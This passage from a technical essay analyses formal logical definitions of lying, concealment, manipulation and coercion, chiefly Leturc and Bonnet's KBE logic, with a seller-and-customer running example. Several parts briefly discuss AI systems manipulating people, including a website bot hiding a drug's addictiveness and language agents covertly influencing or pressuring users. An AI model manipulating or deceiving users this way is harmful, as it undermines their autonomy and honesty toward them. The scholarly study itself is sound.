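
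The first definition is the standard one, which Sakama and colleagues take from the philosopher James Mahon. The liar says what he believes to be false and intends the listener to believe it. He is lying even if the statement is true or the listener doesn't believe it. The definition does not entail that he hides what he really believes. To see this, take the worlds w and u from the countermodel with the same belief relations, and let the seller's intention relation lead only to w and his communication relation only to u. BIC allows this. At w he tells the customer φ, believes ¬φ and intends her to believe φ, so he is lying. Yet she believes that he believes ¬φ, and he does not intend otherwise.

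A real liar usually has to hide his disbelief, because his word is the only evidence he offers. If the customer knew that he disbelieved his own claim, his making it would give her no reason to believe it. But BIC has no principle connecting what the customer knows about the seller's belief to what she believes herself, and a seller who can show her a certificate does not have to rely on his word.

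The second definition covers liars who care more about what the listener thinks of them. In an example of Mahon's, a crime boss has found out that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, who does not suspect that the boss knows. The boss tells the agent that the organisation has no informants. The agent knows this is false, but the boss can hope to make him think that the boss believes it. If the agent believes that the boss believes the claim, consistency implies that the agent does not believe that the boss believes the opposite. So the boss intends to hide his contrary belief, and that is his whole purpose in lying.

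Bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense, comes from people who do not care whether what they say is true. Sakama and colleagues represent this indifference as having no belief either way. One of their examples is a salesperson on commission who praises a product's quality without knowing anything about it. He intends the customer to believe him, so they call this intentional bullshit. He may want to hide that he doesn't know whether the product is good.

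Hiding a fact is different from hiding a belief about it, but the two are easy to confuse in cases of withholding and half-truths. A seller who withholds intends the customer not to believe that the battery falls short, but the customer may still believe that the seller thinks it does. Sakama and colleagues prove that lying about φ implies withholding ¬φ, but this result also concerns the fact rather than the belief about it. Following the philosopher Thomas Carson, they distinguish withholding information, which is failing to offer it, from concealing it, which is acting to stop someone from finding out. KBE describes only outcomes, so it treats withholding and concealing alike.

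In their example of a half-truth, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job, but not that the company is close to bankruptcy. He expects her to infer that he will have a stable income, which he believes to be false. The table omits two conditions, that he does not think she already believes this and that he expects her to infer it from what he says. Like the others in this group, the definition does not include what Mary thinks John believes about his income. If she thinks he worries too much about money, she might infer that his income will be stable even if she thinks he believes otherwise.

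In O'Neill's earlier logic of lying, which Sakama and colleagues also discuss, communicating φ partly means intending the listener to believe that one believes φ. Under this definition, every lie is a lie about truthfulness, and every liar intends to hide the contrary belief.

### Credulous, sceptical and belief-revising listeners

Van Ditmarsch models what a lie does to the listener and leaves out the speaker's intentions. An announcement of φ is a lie if the speaker believes ¬φ, truthful if he believes φ, and a bluff if he believes neither. In all three cases, a credulous listener's belief relation loses only the links to worlds where the speaker does not believe φ. Afterwards she believes that he believes what he said. For a factual claim such as the ten-hour one, it therefore follows from this update that the contrary belief is hidden, as long as at least one link remains.

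The credulous listener therefore assumes that the speaker is sincere, which is the first half of Liau's cautious trust, but she need not assume the second half, that what the speaker believes is true. If she considers it possible that the seller believes the ten-hour claim and is wrong, she still considers it possible after the announcement, and she does not come to believe the claim. This cannot happen in van Ditmarsch's simplest example, because the listener there assumes that the speaker knows whether the claim is true.

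The problem is worse for the customer in the countermodel, who considers only one world possible, one where the seller disbelieves the claim. If he now tells her that the battery lasts ten hours, she loses her link to that world and has no others left. Her beliefs become inconsistent, and she counts as believing everything, including that he is lying.

Van Ditmarsch's sceptical listeners are supposed to avoid this by rejecting announcements that contradict what they already believe. He illustrates them with a riddle in which Anne and Bill each hear a natural number and know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says that she knows Bill's number, which is a lie, since for all she knows it could be 1 or 3. Bill thinks that she has 2 or 4, and she could not know his number in either case. A credulous Bill ends up with inconsistent beliefs. A sceptical Bill still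 thinks that she has 2 or 4, but the failed lie gives him reason to think that she has 2. If she had 4, she would have known that he could not believe her. With 2, she could hope that he had 1, in which case he would have believed her and concluded that she had 0.

The safeguard for sceptics has a gap, however. By van Ditmarsch's definition, a sceptic checks whether she already believes the *claim* to be false, not whether she believes that the speaker disbelieves it. The customer in the countermodel believes the claim, so it passes the check, and she updates as a credulous listener would and loses her last link. A sceptic who disbelieves the claim keeps her beliefs about the battery and leaves open whether the seller is honest, bluffing or lying. His contrary belief is hidden from her only if she had already ruled it out.

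The belief-revising listener gives up old beliefs where necessary to stay consistent. She finds it most plausible that a speaker is truthful, less plausible that he is bluffing and least plausible that he is lying, and this ranking takes priority over her earlier view of which worlds are plausible. Suppose she believed but did not know that the seller disbelieved the ten-hour claim. When he makes the claim, she comes to think that he believes it. The hiding is again derived, and here it replaces a correct belief about the seller with a false one. She avoids this mistake only if she knows that he believes the claim to be false, as the customer in the countermodel does. She then concludes that he is lying.

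A listener might also conclude that the speaker is lying and that what he says is true. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes a listener who thinks the speaker is mistaken, because she believes that he believes something false, from one who thinks he is lying, because she believes that he disbelieves what he says. The second listener can still agree with the statement.

### The credible lie

KBE has its own definition of lying. Without a clause about hiding, it would resemble one that Sakama and colleagues attribute to Firozabadi and colleagues, on which an action is deceptive if the agent believes φ to be false and brings it about that someone else believes φ. By that definition the seller with the certificate deceives the customer, even though she knows exactly what he thinks. Leturc and Bonnet require more. In their view a lie also involves a deliberate effort to conceal it, and they call such a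 lie credible:

B_i ¬φ ∧ ⋁_{ψ∈Σ} E^d_i (B_j φ ∧ ¬K_j B_i ¬φ ∧ ψ)

The large ∨ means "for at least one ψ in Σ", where Σ is a finite set of statements that the agents can reason about. The definition needs it because the lie may be part of a larger plan, and in KBE an agent can deliberately bring about a combined effect without deliberately bringing about each part. If the plan contains nothing else, ψ can be a tautology. The seller then believes that the battery falls short, and he deliberately brings it about that the customer believes the ten-hour claim and does not know that the seller disbelieves it.

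The definition thus assumes the contrary belief and includes the intention to hide it. The hiding does not follow from the rest of the definition. At w in the countermodel, the seller believes ¬φ and deliberately makes the customer believe φ, but the customer knows that he believes ¬φ, so he is not telling a credible lie.

Leturc and Bonnet do not use an operator for communication, because telling someone something can be treated as deliberately making them believe it. A seller who secretly adjusts the battery gauge on the display model can therefore tell a credible lie without saying a word. A credible lie also always succeeds, because whatever an agent deliberately brings about actually happens, whereas in BIC a lie can fail to convince anyone.

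The word "credible" is slightly too strong, because the definition requires only that the customer not *know* that the seller disbelieves the claim, and she may still believe that he does. To see this, add to the countermodel a world x where the battery lasts ten hours and the seller believes that it does. Let the customer's knowledge relation connect w, u and x in every direction, let her belief relation lead from all three to u, and replace {w, u} by {w, u, x} as the seller's deliberate effect in those worlds. Let all other relations lead from x only to x. At w she can no longer rule out that the seller believes the claim, so she does not know that he disbelieves it, and the seller deliberately ensures this. His lie is therefore credible by the definition, although she still believes, correctly, that he thinks the battery falls short.

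Replacing ¬K_j B_i ¬φ with ¬B_j B_i ¬φ would exclude her. The seller would then have to hide his contrary belief deliberately, although the name of the concealment theorem suggests that it is hidden automatically.

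## Deliberate concealment and the definition of manipulation

Leturc and Bonnet define manipulation as deliberately instrumentalising another agent while making sure to conceal this. A manipulative seller therefore hides what he is doing, whereas a seller who tells a credible lie hides what he believes. To instrumentalise people is to use them as a means to an end, and Leturc and Bonnet prefer the word to "influence" because they consider only influence over actions. Their definition does not mention truth, so a seller who hides his part in a purchase manipulates the customer even if everything he has told her about the battery is correct.

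The concealment theorem does not imply this kind of hiding, because it also applies to the history teacher, whose pupil can see that the teacher is deliberately making him believe the date 1066. The definition of manipulation therefore has to include hiding as a separate condition.

### Eight forms of manipulation

Let q be the statement that the customer buys the laptop. A manipulation is constructive if the seller gets her to do something and destructive if he stops her from doing it. It is strong if it concerns what she does deliberately and soft if it concerns whatever her actions lead to. The concealment is epistemic if he keeps her from knowing about his influence and doxastic if he keeps her from believing in it. These three distinctions give eight forms, two in each row of the table.

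| Manipulation | Result the seller wants | Epistemic concealment | Doxastic concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft constructive | E_j q | ¬K_j E^d_i E_j q | ¬B_j E^d_i E_j q |
| Strong constructive | E^d_j q | ¬K_j E^d_i E^d_j q | ¬B_j E^d_i E^d_j q |
| Soft destructive | ¬E_j q | ¬K_j E^d_i ¬E_j q | ¬B_j E^d_i ¬E_j q |
| Strong destructive | ¬E^d_j q | ¬K_j E^d_i ¬E^d_j q | ¬B_j E^d_i ¬E^d_j q |

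Written out in full, soft constructive manipulation with epistemic concealment is:

⋁_{ψ∈Σ} E^d_i (E_j q ∧ ¬K_j E^d_i E_j q ∧ ψ)

As in the definition of the credible lie, ψ stands for the rest of the seller's plan. The seller deliberately brings about a combined result in which the customer's actions lead to the purchase and she does not know that he deliberately got her to buy. The other seven formulas have the same form, and an agent manipulates another if at least one of the eight is true. Leturc and Bonnet warn that the reliability of a proof that nobody is manipulating anyone depends on the choice of Σ, which contains only the statements that the agents can reason about. Such a proof would not rule out manipulation by an agent whose plan is outside Σ.

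The examples come from several fields. An advertiser who uses subliminal images gets people to buy while hiding how the influence works, and someone who secretly steers voters towards an option gets them to vote for it deliberately. The eclipse attack on peer-to-peer networks illustrates the destructive forms of manipulation. In this attack, a hacker cuts off all messages to and from one computer while that computer does not "believe" it is under attack.

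The words "strong" and "soft" are misleading in the destructive cases. E^d_j q implies E_j q, so the strong constructive result is more demanding than the soft one. Negation reverses this order, because if her actions do not lead to a purchase at all, she does not deliberately buy. The *soft* destructive result is therefore the more demanding one. For example, if a web form adds an extended warranty to her basket without her noticing, she buys the warranty but not deliberately, which satisfies the strong destructive result but not the soft one.

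In a strong constructive manipulation, the customer knows that she is deliberately buying a laptop, because agents in KBE always know their own deliberate effects, but she does not know that the seller is deliberately getting her to buy it.

Leturc and Bonnet also prove a principle from Roman law, that whoever acts through another acts himself:

E^d_i E_j q ∨ E^d_i E^d_j q → E_i q

If the seller deliberately gets the customer to buy, his actions ensure that her actions ensure the purchase. By axiom T for her actions, his actions therefore also ensure the purchase. Leturc and Bonnet conclude that a manipulator bears some responsibility for illegal acts that the victim commits. However, the formula has no condition requiring concealment, so it applies equally to someone who openly asks for an illegal favour. Its conclusion also contains E_i, not E^d_i, so it does not show that the manipulator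 committed the act deliberately.

### Why the concealment has to be deliberate

Suppose the definition required only that the seller deliberately gets the customer to buy and that she does not know it:

E^d_i E_j q ∧ ¬K_j E^d_i E_j q

A seller might openly recommend a laptop to a customer who is reading messages on her phone. She buys it without realizing that he influenced her. By this formula he has manipulated her, although he hid nothing and would have been happy for her to listen.

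Leturc and Bonnet put the concealment inside E^d_i because only E^d_i excludes ignorance that is a side effect of his actions. Putting E_i in front of the second half would require only that his actions ensure her ignorance, which they could do without his intending it. For example, she might have missed his sales talk because of the music he had put on for his own enjoyment.

The formula also puts both results inside the same E^d_i, which makes the purchase and the concealment parts of one plan. This is weaker than requiring the seller to bring about each result deliberately. If he deliberately brings about each, the combination axiom implies that he deliberately brings about both together, but the reverse does not hold, as in the example of the hazelnut cake. The formula can therefore be true of a seller for whom E^d_i E_j q is false.

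### Coercion, persuasion and source concealment

KBE can also define several of manipulation's neighbours. The table leaves out the "for at least one ψ" in front of each formula.

| Concept | Formula | Leturc and Bonnet's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong constructive manipulation, epistemic | E^d_i (E^d_j q ∧ ¬K_j E^d_i E^d_j q ∧ ψ) | covertly steering a vote |
| Coercion | E^d_i (E^d_j q ∧ K_j E^d_i E^d_j q ∧ ψ) | a robber pointing a gun |
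| Persuasion | E^d_i (B_j φ ∧ ψ) | none |
| Source concealment | E^d_i (B_j φ ∧ ¬K_j E^d_i B_j φ ∧ ψ) | spreading rumours on a stock exchange |

The definition of coercion differs from that of strong manipulation by a single negation sign. An armed robber wants the victim to hand over the wallet and to know who is making him do it, because the gun would be useless if the victim did not notice it.

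Leturc and Bonnet describe coercion as influence "by means of pressure", but nothing in their formula represents pressure. When a customer orders a coffee, she deliberately gets the barista to make one and makes sure that the barista knows this, so her order meets the definition of coercion. To exclude this case, the logic would need some way to express that the target would lose something by refusing, and KBE has no operator for what agents want or stand to lose.

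Persuasion concerns only belief. Leturc and Bonnet call it deception if the plan ψ includes some form of hiding. One kind is source concealment, as when a trader spreads a rumour, which may be true, and hides that he is the one making others believe it. A credible lie hides the speaker's disbelief. Either can occur without the other, since the trader may believe his own rumour, and a seller who lies to a customer's face usually does not hide that he is trying to convince her. If the trader also wants the others to sell their shares and hides this influence, he is manipulating them as well.

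### The online shop

Leturc and Bonnet test their definitions on a small model of an online shop. The seller tells the customer that she can trust him about the product's quality, that she will find nothing better, and that she is free to check for herself. The last remark is a known sales technique, since psychologists have found that telling people they are free to choose can make them more likely to comply.

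This model has four worlds, unrelated to those of the earlier models. Here q means that the customer buys the product, and p means that she trusts the seller about its quality.

| World | What happens | Worlds the customer cannot rule out | Seller's deliberate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | He builds trust to get her to buy, and she buys. | w, v | {w, v}, {w, u, v}, {w, u, a}, {w, v, a} and their overlaps |
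| v | She trusts him and buys, without his deliberately influencing her to. | w, v | {v}, {w, v} |
| u | She buys without trusting him and knows that he meant her to. | u | {u}, {w, u, v} |
| a | She neither trusts him nor buys. | a | {w, a} |

The customer's actions lead to a purchase at w, u and v. The set {w, u, v} is on the seller's list at w and u but not at v or a, so he deliberately gets her to buy at w and u only.

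At w the customer cannot rule out v. In both worlds she trusts him and buys, and she cannot tell whether he built up her trust to make a sale. At v he does not deliberately get her to buy, so at w she does not know that he is doing so. She also lacks this knowledge at v and a, and the set {w, v, a} is also on his list at w. So at w he deliberately gets her to buy and deliberately keeps her from knowing that he is doing so. By the combination axiom he deliberately does both together, which is soft constructive manipulation with epistemic concealment. The other three constructive forms also hold at w, because in this model all her purchases are deliberate and she believes exactly what she knows.

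At u the customer can tell which world she is in, so she knows that the seller is deliberately getting her to buy. World u is the only one where she knows this, and {u} is on the seller's list there. He therefore deliberately ensures both the purchase and her knowledge of his part in it, which makes the formula for coercion true. Yet few people would call this coercion, since nothing in the description of u suggests a threat, and the customer buys even though she dislikes the sales pitch and knows what the seller is doing.

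World v causes a different problem, which Leturc and Bonnet do not mention. They describe v as the world without deliberate influence on the purchase, but by the published formula the seller is a manipulator there too. The worlds w and v are the only ones where the customer buys and does not know that the seller got her to buy. They are also the only ones where she trusts him. Because he deliberately wins her trust at v, the set {w, v} is on his list there. Since E^d_i depends only on sets of worlds, it cannot distinguish winning her trust from manipulating her into a purchase.

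This happens because a seller can deliberately bring about a combined result without deliberately bringing about each part. At v, it is false that the seller deliberately gets her to buy. Nobody can know something false, so the clause about her ignorance is trivially true at v. For the same reason, open influence can also count as manipulation. Suppose a seller aims at a single combined result, in which the customer buys a laptop and he wins the monthly sales contest, and tells her so. If the purchase on its own is not one of his deliberate effects, she cannot know that it is, so he counts as a manipulator under the formula.

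Adding E^d_i E_j q as a separate condition removes both cases. The condition is true at w and false at v. Leturc and Bonnet establish it in their own argument about w before combining it with the concealment, so their conclusion about w still holds. However, the definition no longer covers a manipulator who aims at the purchase only as an inseparable part of something larger. To cover him, it would have to require that he hide the larger plan.

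### Influence without concealment, and secrets that fail

Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, define influence without any clause about hiding. Their logic names individual actions, has an operator X for the next moment, and rates every course of events as good, bad or neutral for each agent. Two of its definitions are:

Persuades(i, j, φ) = K^post_i [i dstit] X B_j φ

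Influences(i, j, φ) = K^post_i [i dstit] X [j rstit] φ

K^post_i stands for what agent i knows given its own choice of action. "dstit" stands for deliberately seeing to something, in the sense that the outcome was avoidable. The "rstit" operator means that the target sees to φ if she is rational. A persuader thus knowingly sees to it that the target will believe something, and an influencer knowingly sees to it that the target will do something if she is rational.

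Persuasive influence connects the two by changing people's choices through their beliefs. Bonnet and colleagues prove that it works on an optimist, someone who compares the best outcomes she considers plausible for each option. If the persuader convinces her that one option can turn out well and no other can, and he knows that she is able to take it, then he influences her to take it. (A pessimist compares the worst outcomes, so he would have to convince her that only this option is free of bad ones.)

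In Bonnet and colleagues' running example, John has back pain, and a bot on a website persuades him to buy a drug while hiding that it is addictive. His wife Ann finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet. The bot influenced John by changing his beliefs, and Ann influenced him by changing his options, which Bonnet and colleagues call regimentation. These definitions apply whether or not John knows what either of them did.

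In KBE, whether an act counts as manipulation depends on deliberate concealment. If Ann deliberately hides from John that she is the one keeping him from his pills, this is soft destructive manipulation. If she tells him, it is not manipulation, and KBE has no other name for openly taking an option away. It is not coercion, because the coercion formula requires the target to do something deliberately, and John has no pills to take.

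The 2021 definition of deception adds only that the persuader believes φ will be false, so, like the definition by Firozabadi and colleagues, it counts the seller with the test certificate as a deceiver. The 2021 paper also returns to the notion of deliberate action that Leturc and Bonnet had rejected using an example of insurance fraud. Requiring knowledge removes part of their objection, because a death the driver did not foresee no longer counts as deliberate, but a death he foresaw and did not want still does.

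Aldini, Fazio and colleagues (2024), in *The Logical Art of Keeping a True Secret*, start from the opposite end and define hiding without influence. Agent i intends to keep φ secret from agent j if:

S_{i,j} φ = K_i φ ∧ B_i ¬K_j φ ∧ I_i (φ ∧ ¬K_j φ)

The keeper of a secret φ knows φ, believes that the other does not know it, and intends that φ be true and the other not know it. Including φ in the intention rules out some perverse ways of keeping a secret. Otherwise, a machine guarding the key to a Bitcoin wallet could keep the key "secret" by destroying the wallet, leaving no true statement about the key to discover. A further axiom, that whoever intends φ also intends to know φ, stops the machine from erasing its only copy of the key.

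To apply this to the battery seller, let the secret be his own disbelief, B_i ¬φ. Agents in this logic know what they believe, so the formula becomes:

B_i ¬φ ∧ B_i ¬K_j B_i ¬φ ∧ I_i (B_i ¬φ ∧ ¬K_j B_i ¬φ)

The seller believes that the battery falls short, believes that the customer does not know he believes it, and intends both his belief and the customer's ignorance of it to continue. This intention is odd when the secret is one's own belief, because the seller must intend to go on disbelieving his own sales pitch. He may not plan to change his mind, just as the machine may not destroy the wallet. A seller who hopes to convince himself of the ten-hour figure is not keeping a true secret, although he has just as much to hide until he succeeds.

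The more important difference from the credible lie is that a secret can fail. Aldini and colleagues prove that S_{i,j} φ does not imply ¬K_j φ. In their countermodel, two agents both know φ, but each believes that the other does not know it and intends to keep it from the other. In the shop example, if a colleague has told the customer without the seller's knowledge that the seller doubts the battery, the seller can still satisfy every condition for keeping his disbelief secret from the customer, who already knows about it.

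Under E^d_i, if the seller deliberately keeps the customer from knowing something, she does not know it. KBE therefore describes only successful concealment and has no formula for a seller who tries to hide his influence, fails, and makes the sale anyway. By KBE's definitions, he has not manipulated the customer with epistemic concealment, and he has not coerced her either, since he did not mean her to find out. An intention operator like that of Aldini and colleagues would fill this gap by separating the attempt from its outcome.

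In their logic, nobody can keep a person's own beliefs, intentions or knowledge secret from that person, because agents know what they believe, intend and know. The same holds in KBE for beliefs. The seller cannot hide from the customer that she now believes in the ten hours, so he can hide only his part in causing that belief.

### Does manipulation have to be covert?

Leturc and Bonnet take the requirement of concealment from social science. They quote Robert Goodin, who wrote in 1980 that manipulation "actually happens invisibly." He supported this by observing that when we tell people someone is manipulating them, we assume we are telling them something new. Leturc and Bonnet also cite Sapir Handelman's conclusion that the target cannot identify the influence while it is happening. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation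 as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In their view, its deepest harm is to people's autonomy.

The best argument that manipulation requires covertness works by elimination. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and they think manipulation probably requires it. If people are aware of the influence, the system is persuading them when they meaningfully agree to it and coercing them when they do not, so it can manipulate them only if they are unaware.

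Guilt-tripping does not fit either of the first two categories. A mother tells her grown-up son that she will manage somehow, alone at Christmas, after everything she has done for him. He knows exactly what she is doing, resents it and comes home. Most people would call this manipulation. He has not meaningfully agreed to the influence, but she has not coerced him either, at least by the definition that Carroll and colleagues cite from Wood. On that definition, coercion leaves the target only one acceptable option, and the son could have stayed away and lost only his peace of mind. Carroll and colleagues add that coercion leaves the victim's capacity to decide intact and relies on the victim rationally choosing the one option left, whereas guilt works by making a reasonable option feel unacceptable.

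In KBE, the mother's case depends on what she wants her son to know. If she deliberately makes sure he knows that she is getting him to come, she counts as coercing him, like the robber and the customer who orders a coffee. If he notices but she does not care whether he does, her act counts as neither coercion nor manipulation.

Other accounts include open pressure. Carroll and colleagues summarise a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle, which lists pressure as one of three common ways to characterise manipulation, alongside trickery and bypassing reason. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts it as manipulation when a language agent (a system that acts by producing text) pressures someone by imposing a penalty for not doing what it says. On this account, the influence must benefit the agent, but the agent need not intend to manipulate anyone. The account also covers shocking pictures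 of the dangers of smoking, which many people would not call manipulation.

A defender of covertness can reply that the mother does hide something. She may not be as lonely as she claims, or her son may not see how well she has chosen her words. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) takes this approach, requiring only that the manipulator hide something important, which may be the stimulus itself or, where the stimulus is visible, the manipulator's role or intentions.

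The KBE definition of manipulation covers concealment of the manipulator's role, but not of his method. The target must not know E^d_i E_j q, that the seller is deliberately getting her to buy, and the operator leaves out the means by design. In Leturc and Bonnet's own example of subliminal advertising, a viewer may know that an advert got her to buy a drink and that the advertiser meant it to, without knowing about the images flashing between the frames. Leturc and Bonnet say that such an advertiser conceals his "real strategy", but their formula does not class him as a manipulator, because the viewer knows what the formula requires him to conceal. KBE could describe the case with an additional statement about the images and a clause that she does not know it, but someone would then have to decide which facts about the method matter.

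If influence counts as covert whenever the target does not understand how it works, almost all influence is covert. A pupil may not know why a history teacher tells a good story before giving the date, and Carroll and colleagues point out that many AI systems may already count as covert simply because their users do not understand them. People may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or even that it is there, and Carroll and colleagues leave open which of these matters. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that the criterion of hidden influence includes too many harmless cases and misses some important forms of manipulation. These faults are connected, because each broader reading of "hidden" that brings in another case of guilt-tripping also brings in more ordinary teaching and advertising.

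Klenk therefore drops the requirement. In *(Online) Manipulation* he argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden and is defined by carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he renames this the indifference view, because "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators instead of scheming ones. The view concerns why someone chooses a particular way of influencing others. Some people share fake news to show which group they belong to, not to reveal reasons to anyone, and Klenk thinks that in this respect they resemble manipulators more than deceivers.

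This view explains the mother's case better than covertness does. She chooses her words because they will hurt, not because they will help her son see whether he has reason to come. The view also explains what is wrong with the seller at w, who builds trust because trust sells, without referring to what the customer knows. But it makes manipulation depend on why the influencer chose one method over another, so the same sentence about a lonely Christmas could be an honest reason from a different mother. This distinction can't be expressed in KBE, which represents what agents deliberately bring about but not why they chose their means.

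*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* stands between the two views. It keeps hiddenness as a condition but, drawing on Klenk, also counts cases where the influencer merely disregarded that some aspect of the influence stayed hidden. A seller who notices that the music is drowning out his sales talk and does not care would be a manipulator on this account but not in KBE. Recent work on language models also treats covertness as inessential. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree and as one of several features that a case of manipulation need not have, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert. This seems right given the evidence of guilt-tripping, and KBE's definition is best read as describing only covert manipulation.

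European law also covers more than covert influence. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The words about consciousness apply only to the subliminal techniques. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough without the objective, a subliminal technique can fall under the prohibition even if nobody intended the distortion. In KBE the same technique would not be manipulation, because the distortion would be a side effect.

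## What the target can know or suspect

Suppose the seller is manipulating the customer and keeps her from knowing about his influence. Let m be E^d_i E_j q, the statement that he deliberately gets her to buy the laptop. Then the following is true:

m ∧ ¬K_j m

Anyone else may know this, but the customer cannot. Suppose she did:

| Line | Formula | Reason | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K_j (m ∧ ¬K_j m) | Supposition | She knows that he is getting her to buy and that she does not know it. |
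| 2 | K_j m | Closure of K_j, from line 1 | She knows that he is getting her to buy. |
| 3 | K_j ¬K_j m | Closure of K_j, from line 1 | She knows that she does not know it. |
| 4 | ¬K_j m | T for K_j, from line 3 | She does not know it. |

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. The derivation uses only axiom T and the step from knowing a conjunction to knowing its parts, so it does not depend on any introspection principle.

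Statements of this form are called Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore's puzzle about saying "p is true but I do not believe p", which sounds absurd although it could easily be true. *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (Holliday and Icard, 2010) traces the later history. Hintikka devoted a chapter of *Knowledge and Belief* to these sentences and noticed that the second-person version, "p is true but you do not know it", is sensible to say. The listener can learn that it was true, but hearing it makes it false. Frederic Fitch's paradox of knowability relies on the same derivation. If there is a truth that someone does not know, the Moore sentence about it is a truth that this person cannot know.

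The result applies to KBE's definition of manipulation only if E^d_i E_j q is added as a separate condition. Epistemic manipulation then implies the Moore sentence, so the customer cannot know that it is happening. Without the added condition, a customer can know that the formula is true, for example if the seller has told her about his plan to win the sales contest.

The version for doxastic concealment is m ∧ ¬B_j m, which the target cannot believe. If she did, she would believe m and also believe that she does not believe m. By positive introspection, she would also believe that she believes m, and D rules out holding these last two beliefs together. The argument depends on positive introspection. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, gives a model in which someone with consistent beliefs believes a Moore sentence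 because she is wrong about what she believes. KBE does not allow such mistakes.

### Other sentences that nobody can learn

Holliday and Icard asked which other sentences become false when someone learns them. They treat learning a sentence as discarding every world where it is false. A sentence is self-refuting if learning it always makes it false, and unsuccessful if this happens at least sometimes. They prove that every sentence that is self-refuting in S5 or a weaker logic is a Moore sentence in a generalised sense. This may not be obvious until the sentence is rewritten in a standard form, where each of its alternatives asserts something and denies that the agent has information about it. For a single agent with both positive and negative introspection, a somewhat looser version of this pattern also explains all the unsuccessful sentences.

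The second result does not hold for KBE's logic of knowledge, S4.2, because that logic lacks negative introspection. Holliday and Icard's counterexample, put in terms of the shop, is the sentence "you do not know whether he is getting you to buy". Suppose that he isn't, but that the customer cannot rule out a world in which he is and she knows it. The sentence is true in the actual world but false in that one, so when she learns it, she rules that world out. She then knows that he is not getting her to buy, although the sentence stated no fact about him, and so the sentence has become false.

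Yamada studies sentences that an agent can never know, counting any true belief as knowledge. Such a sentence φ is always equivalent to "φ, and the agent does not believe φ". This follows almost immediately from the definition, since a sentence that can never be both true and believed is true only when the agent does not believe it. A more substantial result, building on Holliday and Icard's work, is that for a single agent in S5 these are exactly the sentences that always become false if someone announces them often enough.

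The equivalence with Moore sentences also holds for each of several agents, but the unknowable sentence may then be about what someone else knows. One of Yamada's examples, with m filled in, describes a manipulator who is aware of his success:

m ∧ K_i ¬K_j m

Take the sentence "The seller is getting the customer to buy, and he knows that she does not know it." The customer cannot know this sentence. By T, whatever the seller knows is true, so the sentence implies her Moore sentence, "He is getting me to buy, and I do not know it." The seller can know the original sentence. In KBE he always does if he deliberately gets her to buy and deliberately hides it, because agents know what they are deliberately doing. If B_i replaces K_i, the sentence says only that he believes she does not know. She can know this version, because his belief may be false. In that case she knows that he is getting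 her to buy, and he has not noticed that she knows.

Another of Yamada's examples shows that a person can believe that at least one of two Moore sentences is true. Suppose the customer has decided to buy both the laptop and an extended warranty, and has learned that the seller secretly gets a bonus for one of them. She can then know that he is covertly getting her to buy the laptop or covertly getting her to buy the warranty, as long as she cannot tell which. KBE therefore supports Handelman's conclusion about targets only for a particular influence, since a target can know that someone is manipulating her in one way or another.

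### Suspecting correctly

Epistemic concealment prevents the customer from knowing m, but she may still correctly believe it, perhaps because she has noticed that the seller glances at his colleague whenever she hesitates. The model below, which does not come from Leturc and Bonnet, shows that KBE allows such a belief.

| World | What happens | Customer's knowledge relation leads to | Customer's belief relation leads to | Seller's deliberate effects |
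|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | He deliberately gets her to buy, and she buys. | x, y | x | {x, y} |
| y | She buys, but he is not deliberately getting her to. | x, y | x | none |
| z | She does not buy. | z | z | none |

The seller's knowledge and belief relations, and both agents' action relations, link each world only to itself. The customer has no deliberate effects, so only the soft form of constructive manipulation can occur.

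Her actions lead to a purchase at x and y. The set {x, y} is on the seller's list only at x, so m is true there and nowhere else. At x:

- She believes m, because her belief relation leads only to x.
- She does not know m, because she cannot rule out y.
- The seller is manipulating her. She does not know m in any of the three worlds, so {x, y} is also the set of worlds where she buys and does not know m, and this set is on his list.

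The model meets KBE's conditions. The customer's knowledge relation is reflexive, transitive and confluent. Her belief relation links each world to exactly one world, which is linked to itself. This relation is contained in her knowledge relation and is the same at x and y. The set {x, y} excludes z, so the seller is not bringing about a tautology. He can also tell all three worlds apart.

She would be ignorant of m whatever he did, so the concealment here is arguably not deliberate. Adding a fourth world, u, meets this objection. At u he openly gets her to buy and she knows it, so her knowledge and belief relations lead from u only to u. His list at u contains {x, y, u}, the set of worlds where she buys. His list at x contains that set, the set {x, y, z} where she does not know m, and their overlap {x, y}. At x he now deliberately brings about her ignorance as a separate result, and she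 still believes m without knowing m.

In both versions she also knows that she does not know m. She therefore believes "he is getting me to buy, and I do not know that he is". This resembles a Moore sentence, but it combines belief with knowledge, and no principle of KBE makes it inconsistent.

### Stalnaker's principle

Robert Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief does have such a principle, B φ → B K φ. This is the principle of Lenzen's that KBE leaves out, although Leturc and Bonnet cite Stalnaker's work to support the rules they do use to connect knowledge and belief. With this principle, a customer who believes m also believes that she knows m, so by D she cannot believe that she does not know it. The principle therefore rules out the customer in the model, who believes m at x but does not believe that she knows it.

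But it does not rule out correct suspicion in general. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* shows that even in Stalnaker's system someone can have a true belief that is not knowledge. We can adapt the counterexample to the four worlds x, y, z and u by changing only the customer's relations. Let her knowledge relation lead from x to x, y and u, from y to y and u, and from u only to u. Let her belief relation lead from all three to u, and leave her relations at z unchanged.

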